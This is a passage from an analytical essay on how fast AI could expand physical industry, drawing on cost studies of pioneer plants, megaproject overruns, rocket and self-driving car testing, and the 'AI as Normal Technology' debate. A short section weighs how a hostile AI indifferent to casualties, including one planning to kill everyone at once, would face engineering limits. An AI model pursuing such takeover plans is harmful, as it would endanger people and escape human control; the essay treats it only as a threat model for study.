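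Several producers have since failed or retreated. In 2022 GOOD Meat announced plans for tanks of 250,000 litres, five times the size Humbird had found cheapest. Its chief executive, Josh Tetrick, later conceded that plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars were not commercially viable. The company's much smaller plant in Singapore, with tanks of up to 6,000 litres, never opened. A court official has seized the equipment and will auction it on 15 December, according to *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction* (Watson, 2026). The tanks never ran, so their sale is evidence about the company's finances, not about whether cells would have grown in them. Another producer, Believer Meats, is defunct, and its competitor Upside Foods has confirmed interest in buying its factory, according to *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer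 Meats* (Harvey, 2026).

The best opposing evidence comes from Upside itself. *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch* (Ataman, 2026) reports that the company's 20,000-litre tanks can make more than a million pounds of chicken a year, which it sells to restaurants and canteens at prices comparable to premium organic chicken. Upside credits cheaper nutrients and the removal of animal serum from the liquid in which the cells grow. This is progress on the most difficult part of Humbird's cost estimate. But the prices do not show that pure cultured meat costs less than $25 a kilogram, because Upside blends its cells with soy protein, pea fibre and olive oil, and could be selling the new product below cost. A million pounds is about 450 tonnes, or 7% of the output of Humbird's model plant.

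The cultivated meat industry also has problems outside engineering. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026), also mentions slow regulation and sceptical consumers, and Florida and Texas have banned the product. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, argues that costs have fallen by orders of magnitude in less than a decade. That is compatible with Humbird's analysis, because the first samples were so expensive that the meat could still cost more than chicken after such a fall.

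### Scaling by adding identical units

Solar power avoids much of this. A solar farm with a million panels uses the same kind of panel as a house with ten. Each panel loses heat from its own surface no matter how many others are nearby, so a company that has tested a few panels for long enough knows most of what it needs to know about a million. A broken panel reduces the farm's output by a millionth, while a blocked pipe can shut down a whole chemical plant. Engineers can also test a new panel design without building a new power station.

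Batteries work in much the same way, except that packing thousands of cells tightly together creates one large hot object with little surface area for its volume. Big battery packs therefore need cooling channels between the cells.

Some chemical companies use a similar approach. In a flow reactor, liquid reacts as it moves through narrow channels, so it is always close to a cooled wall. cpp's *Continuous flow reactor technology*, a trade article promoting one such product, describes a 40-millilitre reactor that produces 0.7 kilograms an hour. Running for 8,000 hours a year, it would make 5.6 tonnes, so a company that wanted 1,000 tonnes a year would need about 180 of them, or fewer, larger ones.

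Using many small units instead of a few large ones tends to be uneconomical when each unit needs a lot of supporting equipment. In Humbird's estimate for a 1,000-litre tank, the vessel and stirrer account for only $59,000 of the $774,000 cost. Instruments and wiring cost $454,000, and they cost hardly more for a tank twenty times the size. Twenty small tanks would therefore cost ten times as much as one large one. Humbird also modelled a plant that used 96 tanks of 2,000 litres and continuously replaced the liquid around the cells. It would cost twice as much to build as the plant with 24 large tanks, and its meat would cost $51 a kilogram. A solar panel needs almost no instruments, so splitting a solar farm into small units adds little to its cost.

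The factories that make the units still have to go through scale-up. A researcher can coat a few square centimetres of battery electrode by hand, but a factory has to coat kilometres of foil evenly and keep moisture out. Solar manufacturers need very pure silicon, which comes from large chemical plants. Once a factory works, though, its owner can build another to the same design. An automated industry that made more of today's robots, solar panels and batteries could expand largely by copying existing plants, and would face the full difficulty of scale-up mainly when it needed a new material or process.

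## How far do first-of-a-kind plants miss their estimates?

KiOR and the cultured meat companies are individual cases that a critic of AI forecasts could have picked because they failed. Finding out how often new processes disappoint requires results from successful plants as well. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study by the American research organisation RAND, includes both. The US Department of Energy paid for the study because the government was about to subsidise plants that would make liquid fuel from coal and shale. Too few such plants existed for statistical analysis, so the study used data from plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries.

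Thirty-four companies gave the researchers confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, with about 400 facts on each. The plants cost $175 million on average in 1980 dollars. Most were pioneer plants, but the researchers included some standard ones for comparison.

| Stage of the project | Average length in months | Range in months |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
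| Project definition (choosing a site, layout and main equipment) | 14 | 0–54 |
| Detailed engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |

These averages add up to 90 months, or seven and a half years, but the stages overlap. Construction usually begins when engineers have finished less than half the design, although a company building a pioneer plant may wait until the design is almost complete. If construction starts halfway through the engineering, the total falls to about 80 months. The research average includes standard plants, which needed no research, so a typical pioneer plant probably took longer.

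Research, definition and engineering account for 59 of the 90 months. A capable AI could presumably shorten these stages a great deal, except where the research depends on pilot plants or other physical trials. Even if it finished all three instantly, construction and start-up would still take 31 months. Construction delays came mostly from late materials, labour problems, bad weather and strikes, and rarely from design mistakes. Better designs therefore wouldn't speed up construction much, but robots might.

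### Cost

The researchers compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with what the plants finally cost. They converted all the figures to 1980 dollars and removed the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and deliberate changes to a plant's size or products. After these corrections, the average estimate was 78% of the actual cost. The outside causes that companies often blamed for their overruns explained only about a quarter of the total underestimation.

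| When the company made the estimate | Range the industry expected, as a share of actual cost | Average estimate, as a share of actual cost | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research | 60–140% | 49% | 7 |
| Between research and the first request for funds | 70–130% | 62% | 18 |
| At the first request for funds, after project definition | 80–120% | 78% | 30 |
| With at least 30% of the engineering done | 90–110% | 83% | 27 |
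| With the engineering nearly done | 95–105% | 93% | 24 |

The industry expected its errors to fall evenly on either side of the true cost, but at every stage the average estimate was too low. The real record was probably worse than the table shows. In several cases managers rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back for reduction. The reduced estimates, which the table excludes, were usually even further from the true cost.

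Merrow and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of several factors that best fits the data. Their equation for cost is:

estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111L − kP

The next table explains the variables and applies the equation to a hypothetical plant that uses a lot of new technology and whose process is still in research and development.

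| Variable | Meaning | Example | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +1.122 |
| N | Percentage of the estimated cost that pays for technology new to commercial use | 50 | −0.149 |
| I | Trouble with impurities during development, from 0 (none) to 5 (major) | 4 | −0.085 |
| C | Number of linked process steps in the plant | 6 | −0.068 |
| L | Percentage of three items that the estimate includes: land, initial stocks and spare parts, and staff costs before opening | 33 | +0.037 |
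| P | How vague the project still is, from 2 (fully defined) to 8 (not defined at all) | 6 | −0.382 |
| Total | | | 0.475 |

P is the sum of two scores, one for how much engineering remains and one for how little the company knows about the layout, the soil and water at the site, and the environmental and safety rules. P's weight, k, is 0.0636 while the process is in research and development and 0.0401 once it has run at or near commercial scale. The three items in L came from a checklist of more than twenty, and none of the others were statistically relevant. Merrow and colleagues suspect that L reflects how detailed an estimate was in general rather than a special effect of those three items.

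A ratio of 0.475 means that a plant estimated at $100 million would cost about $210 million. The largest part of the error comes from how vaguely the project is defined. Suppose the company completes its development work, surveys the site, finishes the engineering and includes all three items in the estimate, but changes nothing about the plant. P then falls to 2, k falls to 0.0401 and L rises to 100. The ratio rises to 0.85 because the estimate is now closer to the plant's cost, which has not changed.

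The cost equation therefore measures the error in forecasts of a new technology's cost, not the cost itself. As Merrow and colleagues point out, a pioneer plant can far exceed its estimate and still be cheaper than the technology it replaces. Their results are a good reason to distrust early cost estimates for a new industry, including one designed by AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the industry would be unaffordable.

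### Output

Companies usually assumed that a new plant would produce 85 to 95% of its design capacity, with the rest lost to maintenance. The 43 plants with output data averaged about 40% of design capacity in their first three months and 72% in months 7 to 12, a period chosen to exclude ordinary start-up trouble. In that later period, 22 of the 43 were still below 85%, and nearly a quarter were below 50%. Owners of many plants in this last group later gave up on reaching the original target. A plant that does not work well after a year rarely improves much without substantial new investment.

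The nine plants with no new process steps averaged 94% of design capacity. The other 34 averaged 66%. The kind of material also made a large difference, since the 15 plants that mainly processed solids averaged 49% and the 28 that processed liquids or gases averaged 84%. The equation for output is:

output as a percentage of design capacity = 85.77 − 9.69n + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.91S

| Variable | Meaning | Example | Effect on output |
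|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | +85.8 |
| n | Number of process steps new to commercial use | 3 | −29.1 |
| B | Percentage of the heat and mass balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants | 25 | +8.3 |
| W | Trouble with waste handling during development, from 0 to 5 | 3 | −12.4 |
| S | 1 if the plant mainly processes solids, otherwise 0 | 1 | −17.9 |
| Total | | | 34.7 |

The hypothetical plant would produce about 35% of its planned output. Such shortfalls matter for any model of industrial growth that assumes new plants reach full output on schedule.

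The number of new steps in a plant predicted its output better than their share of its cost did. A cheap step can stop a whole plant as easily as an expensive one. Most of the trouble came from the new steps, and once the researchers had allowed for them, neither the total number of steps nor the plant's size made a difference.

The same equation predicts much higher output for a second plant of the imaginary design. If the first plant has run long enough to supply all the balance equations, n falls to 0, B rises to 100, and the predicted output is 88%, even with the same waste problems. This is only an extrapolation, because the researchers compared different plants and did not follow successive copies of one design. They did expect later plants to improve markedly, provided that the company waits for the first plant to operate, passes on what it has learned and doesn't add unnecessary innovations.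 A company that builds its second plant before the first one runs loses much of this benefit. An AI trying to expand an industry quickly would face the same choice between waiting for results and copying a design that might not work.

Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a company's use of development facilities and either the accuracy of its estimates or its plant's output, despite the usual advice to build a pilot plant first. Missing data hampered this part of the analysis, and some companies built pilot plants only for processes they could not otherwise understand, which would hide any benefit. The researchers still counted a step as new in both equations if it had worked only at small scale, so they recommended that demonstration plants use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant.

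A company can know nearly all the variables in the two equations before it pays for detailed engineering, so companies could have predicted and planned for many of the disappointments. Merrow and colleagues suggest that companies failed to learn because many did not keep or analyse the right records, and because they treated each bad project as a special case. An AI with good records could avoid these mistakes. It could also introduce new steps one at a time, as Merrow and colleagues recommend where the process allows it, but this would take several rounds of plants instead of one.

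### Designs from theory and designs from experience

The variable that tracked output most closely was B, the share of the heat and mass balance equations that engineers took from earlier commercial plants. Engineers use these equations to size each pump, pipe and vessel. When no earlier plant can supply the data, they must calculate the flows from theory. If they underestimate how much material leaves the first step, the equipment for every later step may be too small.

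The correlation between B and output was +0.76, where +1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The number of new steps alone explained about 45% of the variation in output, and adding B raised this to 80%. B had no significant correlation with the number of new steps, so it was not just another measure of novelty. In the full equation, a plant with all its balances from earlier plants would produce 33 percentage points more than an otherwise identical plant with none.

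This is some of the best statistical evidence for the engineering objection. The engineers who relied on theory were professionals with large sums at stake, and their companies believed they understood the chemistry well enough to build a plant. Their designs still performed much worse than those based on experience. An AI that designed a whole industry from first principles would start with B close to zero.

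But the correlation has other possible explanations. Merrow and colleagues were surprised by its strength and suspected that B partly measured where in the plant the new steps were. Engineers can take nearly all the balances from earlier plants if only the last of ten steps is new, but if the first step is new, they have to make assumptions about everything that follows. Some of the lost output would then come from the position of the new equipment and not from the use of theory. A low B could also mean that some balances were unknown, so the comparison is not purely between theory and experience.

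The study also can't show how a much better theorist would have done. Human engineers did all the calculations, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, and the data don't include a measure of each engineer's skill. Only 26% of the balances for plants that processed solids came from earlier plants, compared with 69% for other plants, and the researchers strongly suspected that theory was much more primitive for solids than for liquids and gases. If poor theory was the problem, an AI with a better theory could have recovered some of the lost output.

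Other errors come from missing facts. General reasoning about chemistry can't reveal which impurities are in the coal from a particular mine. Someone has to measure them, though not necessarily by building a full-sized plant. The correlation of +0.76 combines both kinds of error, and the study doesn't separate them.

### How far to trust the equations

The cost equation explains 83% of the variation in the accuracy of cost estimates, and the output equation explains 90% of the variation in output. These figures overstate how well the equations would predict the results of a new plant. The researchers chose the output equation's four variables from more than two dozen candidates, and they used the same 43 plants to choose the variables and to check the equation. The 106 cost estimates came from only 40 plants, so they are not fully independent.

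Two of the variables, trouble with impurities and trouble with waste, were rated by company engineers who already knew how the plant had turned out. An engineer might well remember more development problems at a plant that later failed. When engineers rated projects still in development, they rarely disagreed by more than one point, which suggests the ratings are consistent but doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

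Companies volunteered for the study and chose which plants to offer. The researchers asked them not to pick a plant only because its results were unusual, but had no way to enforce this. The researchers then dropped 14 of the original 58 plants because key data were missing. Companies that keep good records may be better run, which would make the results look too favourable. But the researchers also deliberately sought innovative plants and plants that handle solids, so the averages make the industry as a whole look worse than it is.

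Both equations are linear, so each extra new step lowers predicted output by the same 9.69 points, whether it is the first or the sixth. This cannot hold at the extremes, where predictions range from 119% of design capacity, for a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste problems and all its balances from earlier plants, to −11%, for a solids plant with six new steps, the worst waste problems and no balances from earlier plants. The equations are therefore least reliable for radically new technology, where nearly every step would be new. Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987), in *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, ran into a milder version of this problem when they applied the method to a new type of power station. They found the results reasonable, but concluded that wider use on advanced power plants would require data from four to six more projects.

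The sample is also more than 45 years old. Engineers now have far better computers and instruments, which could have reduced the extra cost overruns and output shortfalls that come with new technology. Merrow and colleagues found no improvement in cost estimates or output over the roughly 12 years their sample covered, but that period ended before most engineers had a computer on their desk.

### Later and larger projects

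Later studies mostly cover megaprojects, which cost around a billion dollars or more, and few of them isolate new technology. Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden (1988), in *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects*, examined 52 civilian projects that cost from $500 million to over $10 billion. Kubic (2014), in *Construction Cost Growth for New Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, summarises their cost data for 47 of the projects, measured from the start of detailed design:

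| Type of project | Number | Average final cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries | 12 | 1.63 |
| Process plants | 16 | 1.67 |
| Mineral extraction | 7 | 1.99 |
| Civil works and transport | 6 | 2.14 |
| Nuclear plants | 6 | 2.57 |
| All | 47 | 1.88 |

First-of-a-kind technology added about 42% to cost growth in this sample, and new materials or construction methods added about 59%. But the best predictor of overruns was regulation, which added from 20% for a refinery to 130% for an American nuclear plant. The 1981 study's figures exclude the cost of unexpected regulations, so the two sets of overruns are not directly comparable. Public ownership also increased overruns. A fast-growing automated industry might avoid some of these legal and political costs, especially if a government was determined to build it, but it would still face the technical ones.

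Merrow later founded the consultancy Independent Project Analysis, which compares projects for oil, chemical and mining companies. In an interview with Oil & Gas IQ, he counted a project as successful if it was safe, cost less than 25% over budget in real terms, finished less than a year late and produced roughly what its owners had planned. In data he presented in 2003, offshore oil and gas projects of $300 million to $600 million were largely successful, but only about half of those above $1 billion succeeded. The 1981 study found no such effect of size on output. Very large projects may fail more often because they are harder to manage rather than because their technology is more difficult. Nearly 70% of the megaprojects in the consultancy's database are joint ventures, whose partners must agree on decisions.

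More recently, the consultancy McKinsey analysed more than 300 projects worth at least $1 billion and found that they ran 79% over their initial budgets and about 18 months late on average (Linder, 2025, *A New Approach to Curb Megaproject Overruns*).

The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled a much larger collection, with more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% went over budget, over schedule or both. Flyvbjerg says in Thought Economics' *Bent Flyvbjerg* that only 0.5% met their budget and schedule and delivered the promised benefits. The collection includes Olympic Games, and a project counts as a failure if it misses its target slightly or if its promoters promised too much. The figures therefore show that optimistic plans are normal almost everywhere, whether or not the technology is new, although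 they are often quoted as evidence of how difficult engineering is.

Some of the largest overruns have involved technology that was not new. The Escravos plant in Nigeria, which turns natural gas into liquid fuel, was estimated at $1.7 billion in 2005, but by 2014 its expected cost had risen to $10 billion. A plant in Qatar already used the same technology at the same capacity. Kubic suspects that the first estimate relied on the Qatari plant and allowed too little for the cost of building in Nigeria. He compared nine built or proposed plants of this kind and found that, after correcting for inflation and location, all but the Qatari one lay within 30% of a single curve relating cost to capacity. This suggests that the early estimates were wrong, rather than that construction went exceptionally badly.

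Kubic also describes two American government projects that did depend on new technology. The Defense Waste Processing Facility, which immobilises nuclear waste, was due to start in early 1991 at a cost of $1.53 billion. Technical problems delayed it until March 1996, and it cost $2.47 billion. The National Ignition Facility, a laser for fusion research, was expected to cost $1.1 billion and be completed in 2002, but it opened in 2009 at $3.5 billion. About $1 billion of the difference was research that the government had originally budgeted for separately. If that research is added to the original estimate, the overrun was roughly two-thirds. Neither overrun is worse in percentage terms than the average for megaprojects, but the delays of five and seven years are long compared with the timescales in some forecasts of AI-driven transformation.

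Overruns also differ greatly between types of technology. *How big energy projects get done* reports Flyvbjerg's average cost overruns for completed energy projects:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

According to Flyvbjerg's book, quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, nuclear projects also take 65% longer than planned on average, and a few overrun by several hundred per cent. The averages probably understate the problem for nuclear power because they leave out unfinished projects.

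A separate study of energy projects around the world supports the ranking. More than 60% of the projects went over budget, but solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or below their expected cost, according to the Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025). The study also covered hydrogen plants and carbon capture, so it compared solar power with more than just reactors and dams (pv magazine, *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers*, 2025).

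Flyvbjerg attributes much of the difference to modularity, since solar farms consist of identical units while each nuclear plant or dam is largely a custom design. This agrees with the 94% average output of the RAND plants that had no new steps. Together, these findings suggest that an automated industry could plan fairly reliably as long as it repeated proven designs. However, the 1% figure covers only solar farms, not the factories that make the panels.

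## How does the cost of failure set the pace of physical trial and error?

An automated industry that only copied proven designs could skip most trial and error, but a new machine or process needs it. The speed of development then depends on how many trials have to follow one another, what each failure costs, and the cycle time, which is the time from one trial of a design, through its result, to the next trial. If a project needs n trials in sequence and each cycle takes time t, the whole series takes n × t. For 50 trials, this gives:

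| Cycle time | Time for 50 trials in sequence |
|---|---|
| One hour | About two days |
| Three months | 12.5 years |
| Two years | 100 years |

Bad failures lengthen a series of trials by adding time for investigation and repairs. If each of n trials takes time t, and a share p of them fail badly and add time r each, the series takes n × (t + pr). When each trial takes three months, half fail badly, and each bad failure adds six months, 50 trials take 25 years instead of 12.5.

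An AI that thinks very quickly can shorten only part of the cycle. Suppose engineers spend one month of a three-month cycle studying the last result and changing the design, and two months building and testing. If an AI did the thinking instantly, 50 trials would still take more than eight years. The AI would save more time by needing fewer trials, and how many it could skip depends on how far reasoning and simulation can replace them.

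### When parallel trials help

A chemist with 1,000 possible catalysts can test 100 at a time and finish in ten rounds, because no test depends on the result of another. Parallel trials help less when each design depends on the previous result.

Suppose a machine involves 50 design decisions with three options each, and engineers can compare the options for one decision only after settling all the earlier ones. If they build three prototypes per round, they settle one decision per round. To settle two decisions in one round, they have to build all nine combinations, and to settle five they have to build 243.

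| Decisions settled per round | Prototypes per round | Rounds | Total prototypes | Time at three months a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 150 | 12.5 years |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 225 | 6.25 years |
| 5 | 243 | 10 | 2,430 | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5 | 295,245 | 1.25 years |

Halving the time takes 50% more prototypes, but a tenfold speed-up takes almost 2,000 times as many. As a rough estimate, if an automated industry could build prototypes for a hundredth of the cost, the original budget would pay for about 15,000 of them, enough to settle seven decisions per round and finish in about two years.

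The calculation assumes the engineers can list every option in advance. Many failures come from something nobody listed, and then the next round has to wait until someone understands the problem.

### What a failure costs in different fields

| Failure | What the developer loses | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A new chip doesn't work | Months of factory time and a new set of masks (the stencils for its circuits), which can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced chips | Nobody |
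| A rocket prototype explodes | The rocket, its engines and sometimes the launch pad | People under the flight path |
| A drug fails in a late trial | Years of work and often tens or hundreds of millions of dollars | The volunteers |
| A chemical reactor explodes | The plant and possibly its staff | The neighbours |

Chip designers simulate their work more thoroughly than almost any other engineers. Even so, in a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of projects produced a fully working chip on the first attempt. The others needed at least one more manufacturing run, but the failures injured no one.

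When a failure could injure people, developers may have to run trials one after another instead of at the same time. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill with organ failure within a day, but they survived. An expert group appointed by the British government then recommended that, in the first human trials of high-risk drugs, doctors treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next. This procedure takes longer, and adding doctors or volunteers would not shorten the wait.

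### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive. Its owners developed the process in a one-litre laboratory reactor and then produced the additive in a vessel of about 9,300 litres. A vessel that much larger is far harder to cool.

On 19 December 2007, the cooling failed during T2's 175th batch. The reaction ran out of control and the vessel exploded, killing four people and injuring 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2009 that T2 had not recognised the danger of a runaway reaction. The cooling system had no backup, and the pressure relief system could not cope with a runaway.

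T2's managers had received warnings. Three of the first ten batches became unexpectedly hot, and the owners adjusted the procedure without finding out why. From the 42nd batch on, they increased the batch size by about a third. A consultant had advised a formal study of the hazards, but investigators found no sign that T2 had done one.

A long run without an explosion can be falsely reassuring. N trials without a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/N. T2's first 174 batches therefore could not rule out an explosion rate of one in 60 batches.

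The investigators reproduced the runaway reaction safely with small samples in a laboratory instrument, so the accident does not show that developers have to learn about such dangers at full size. A careful AI could have ordered the same test before anyone built the plant. The test would have revealed the danger and required only some time and a little material.

### SpaceX and the deliberate loss of rockets

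SpaceX accepts test failures in order to learn faster. Its largest rocket, Starship, has a booster and an upper stage, and the company intends to catch and reuse both. SpaceX flew upper-stage prototypes 11 times between 2019 and 2021, then launched the complete rocket 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026. Ten of the complete rocket's launches succeeded and five failed.

| Date | Flight | Result |
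|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1 | The rocket spins out of control, after badly damaging its launch pad |
| October 2024 | 5 | The launch tower catches a returning booster for the first time |
| January to May 2025 | 7, 8 and 9 | SpaceX loses the first three ships of a new version |
| September 2026 | 14 | Starship reaches orbit for the first time |
| November 2026 | 15 | The tower catches a returning ship for the first time |

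Flight 14 put 26 satellites into orbit even though one engine shut down early, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). Flight 15 lasted 22.5 hours and ended with the tower catching the ship, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

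The average gap between Starship launches was 93 days. At that rate, 50 flights would take almost 13 years, so even a company that tolerates explosions waits months between tests. Much of that time went to repairs and new hardware. SpaceX needed seven months to fly again after the first launch, and another seven to introduce the third version of the rocket. It hoped for up to 25 launches in 2025 and made five. The pace has since improved, with an average of 58 days between the last four flights.

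The new version failed in early 2025, after four successful flights of the old one. An improved design can therefore lose some of the reliability that engineers gained from earlier trials, much as new process steps reduced output at the pioneer plants RAND studied.

SpaceX can use this strategy because Starship has flown without a crew and mostly over water. The risk to others is small but not zero. In January 2025, debris fell on the Turks and Caicos Islands and airliners had to change course. SpaceX launched the next Starship 49 days later.

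Airlines and their regulators cannot treat a crash as routine test data. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, the US aviation regulator grounded the model in March 2019. The main repair was a change to the flight-control software, but Boeing and the regulator took 20 months, until November 2020, to agree that the aircraft was safe. Aviation still learns from failure, by studying each accident exhaustively. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the lessons that the US National Transportation Safety Board draws from each crash as one reason for the dramatic improvement in air safety.

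### Waymo's path from test track to taxi service

Self-driving cars are the clearest case of AI already doing dangerous physical work around the public. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could complete a 150-mile desert course, and the best entrant covered just over seven miles. In 2007 Google hired Sebastian Thrun, who had led the winning team in the second race, to start the project that became Waymo, according to *Companies are racing to make self driving cars but why*. Waymo began running cars without a safety driver in the suburbs of Phoenix in November 2017, as Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* notes. By November 2026 it had 4,488 vehicles in 13 operating areas, about one in every 60,000 motor vehicles in the US.

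The cost of failure explains only part of those 19 years. For much of that time the software could not drive well enough, and a more capable AI would have shortened that part. But developers still have to prove that even excellent software is safe. The US had 1.35 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self driving cars*. By the same 3/N rule, a fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe.

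These test miles can be driven in parallel. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need ten years, while 4,488 cars would need about 12 weeks. But thousands of unproven cars would put the public at risk during the test, and each major software change makes the earlier miles less relevant. A 2016 paper cited in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* therefore argues that developers and regulators need other ways to measure safety.

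Uber's experience shows how much one failure can set back testing. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, when the fleet had driven only about 3 million miles. Streetsblog's *Car companies failed at regulating themselves* (2018) reports that Uber's backup drivers had to intervene every 13 miles on average, compared with every 5,600 miles at Waymo. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020.

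Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That distance is enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries but not of deaths, because average human drivers would have caused only about four deaths over it. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* points out that only Waymo publishes such detailed data, so outsiders can't easily check whether rival companies match this record.

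Even so, Waymo stopped freeway driving twice in 2026. In June it recalled the software on all its cars and suspended freeway driving after several of them entered closed sections of road. It later resumed, but between 1 October and 9 November its cars drove into closed lanes 11 more times (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One car also tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

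By 30 November Waymo had issued two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one because its cars did not reliably stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each covered all 4,488 vehicles. When Waymo filed the notices, it had already fixed one problem with new software but was still working on the other.

The recalls also show a disadvantage of skills that machines can copy. If a human taxi driver ignores a police officer, the authorities can suspend that driver, but if a driverless car does, they have reason to suspect the whole fleet because every car runs the same software. But the ban applied only to freeways, and Waymo continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

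### The argument of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the general case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity, but over decades. They divide AI's progress into the invention of new methods, the development of products, their adoption by people and companies, and their diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not lead to sudden diffusion.

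Physical trial and error is most limited where mistakes can kill. Developers find many faults only when people use a product in real conditions, but they can't responsibly expand its use until they have dealt with the known ones. Narayanan therefore argues in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption limits the speed of innovation, and he gives self-driving cars as an example that "took decades". Prospect magazine also mentions Narayanan and Kapoor's work on hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues tested one widely used program at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

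This describes well how hospitals, carmakers and regulators behave. It is weaker as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff from the start and present the essay as a worldview, without answering every counterargument. They also assume that people and organisations will stay in control of how they use AI. A government that feared losing a war might drop many of the usual safety rules.

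Later writing by Narayanan and Kapoor clarifies what their argument depends on. The central claim of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) is more cautious, defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improvement. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still said that human and organisational change would probably set the pace, but it also called resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

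The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* uses the speed of diffusion to support its forecast about jobs, but it relies on resilience rather than slow adoption to protect people from deliberate misuse. It warns that if governments don't invest in resilience, they may have to take more drastic and less effective measures later.

### Developers who don't care about casualties

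One objection to this argument is that an actor indifferent to casualties escapes many of these constraints. A terrorist group, a ruthless government or a hostile AI would not wait for a regulator's approval, pay compensation or ground its fleet after a crash.

Developers who don't care about harming people save the most time where the wait is mainly to protect people, as in drug trials and self-driving cars. They save much less with rockets and chips, where the delay comes from building the next rocket or chip. Nazi Germany used forced labour to make its V-2 missile and accepted the deaths of thousands of prisoners, but it still took almost two years to get from the first successful flight, in October 1942, to the first attacks, in September 1944. The explosion at T2 would have destroyed the reactor whether or not the owners cared about their neighbours' safety.

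Accidents can also reveal a secret project. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments soon suspected an illegal weapons programme, but the programme continued for more than a decade. An indifferent actor may therefore be able to continue a project after discovery if it is powerful enough.

A weapon can also be far less reliable than a taxi and still be useful. Five successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, that a device works at least half the time, whereas a driverless fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An attacker who can try repeatedly may be satisfied with a device that fails half the time. An AI that planned to kill everyone at the same moment, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, could not accept that failure rate, because the survivors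 of a partial attack could fight back.

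## How much industrial knowledge is missing from the written record?

A company that has paid for years of failed trials knows things that a newcomer would have to rediscover. If the company wrote everything down, an AI could read the documents and skip many of the trials. But much of what manufacturers learn is process knowledge, the mostly unwritten know-how for making a product. It exists in people, equipment and routines. A machinist can feel that a drill is about to break. A furnace may run well because someone adjusted it for years without recording the settings, or because a supplier learned from complaints which impurities to avoid. Some process knowledge consists of habits that nobody has noticed.

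The physical chemist Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in 1966 with the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book he described a machine for blowing light bulbs imported by a Hungarian factory. An identical machine worked well in Germany, but the Hungarian one ran for a year without producing a flawless bulb.

### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

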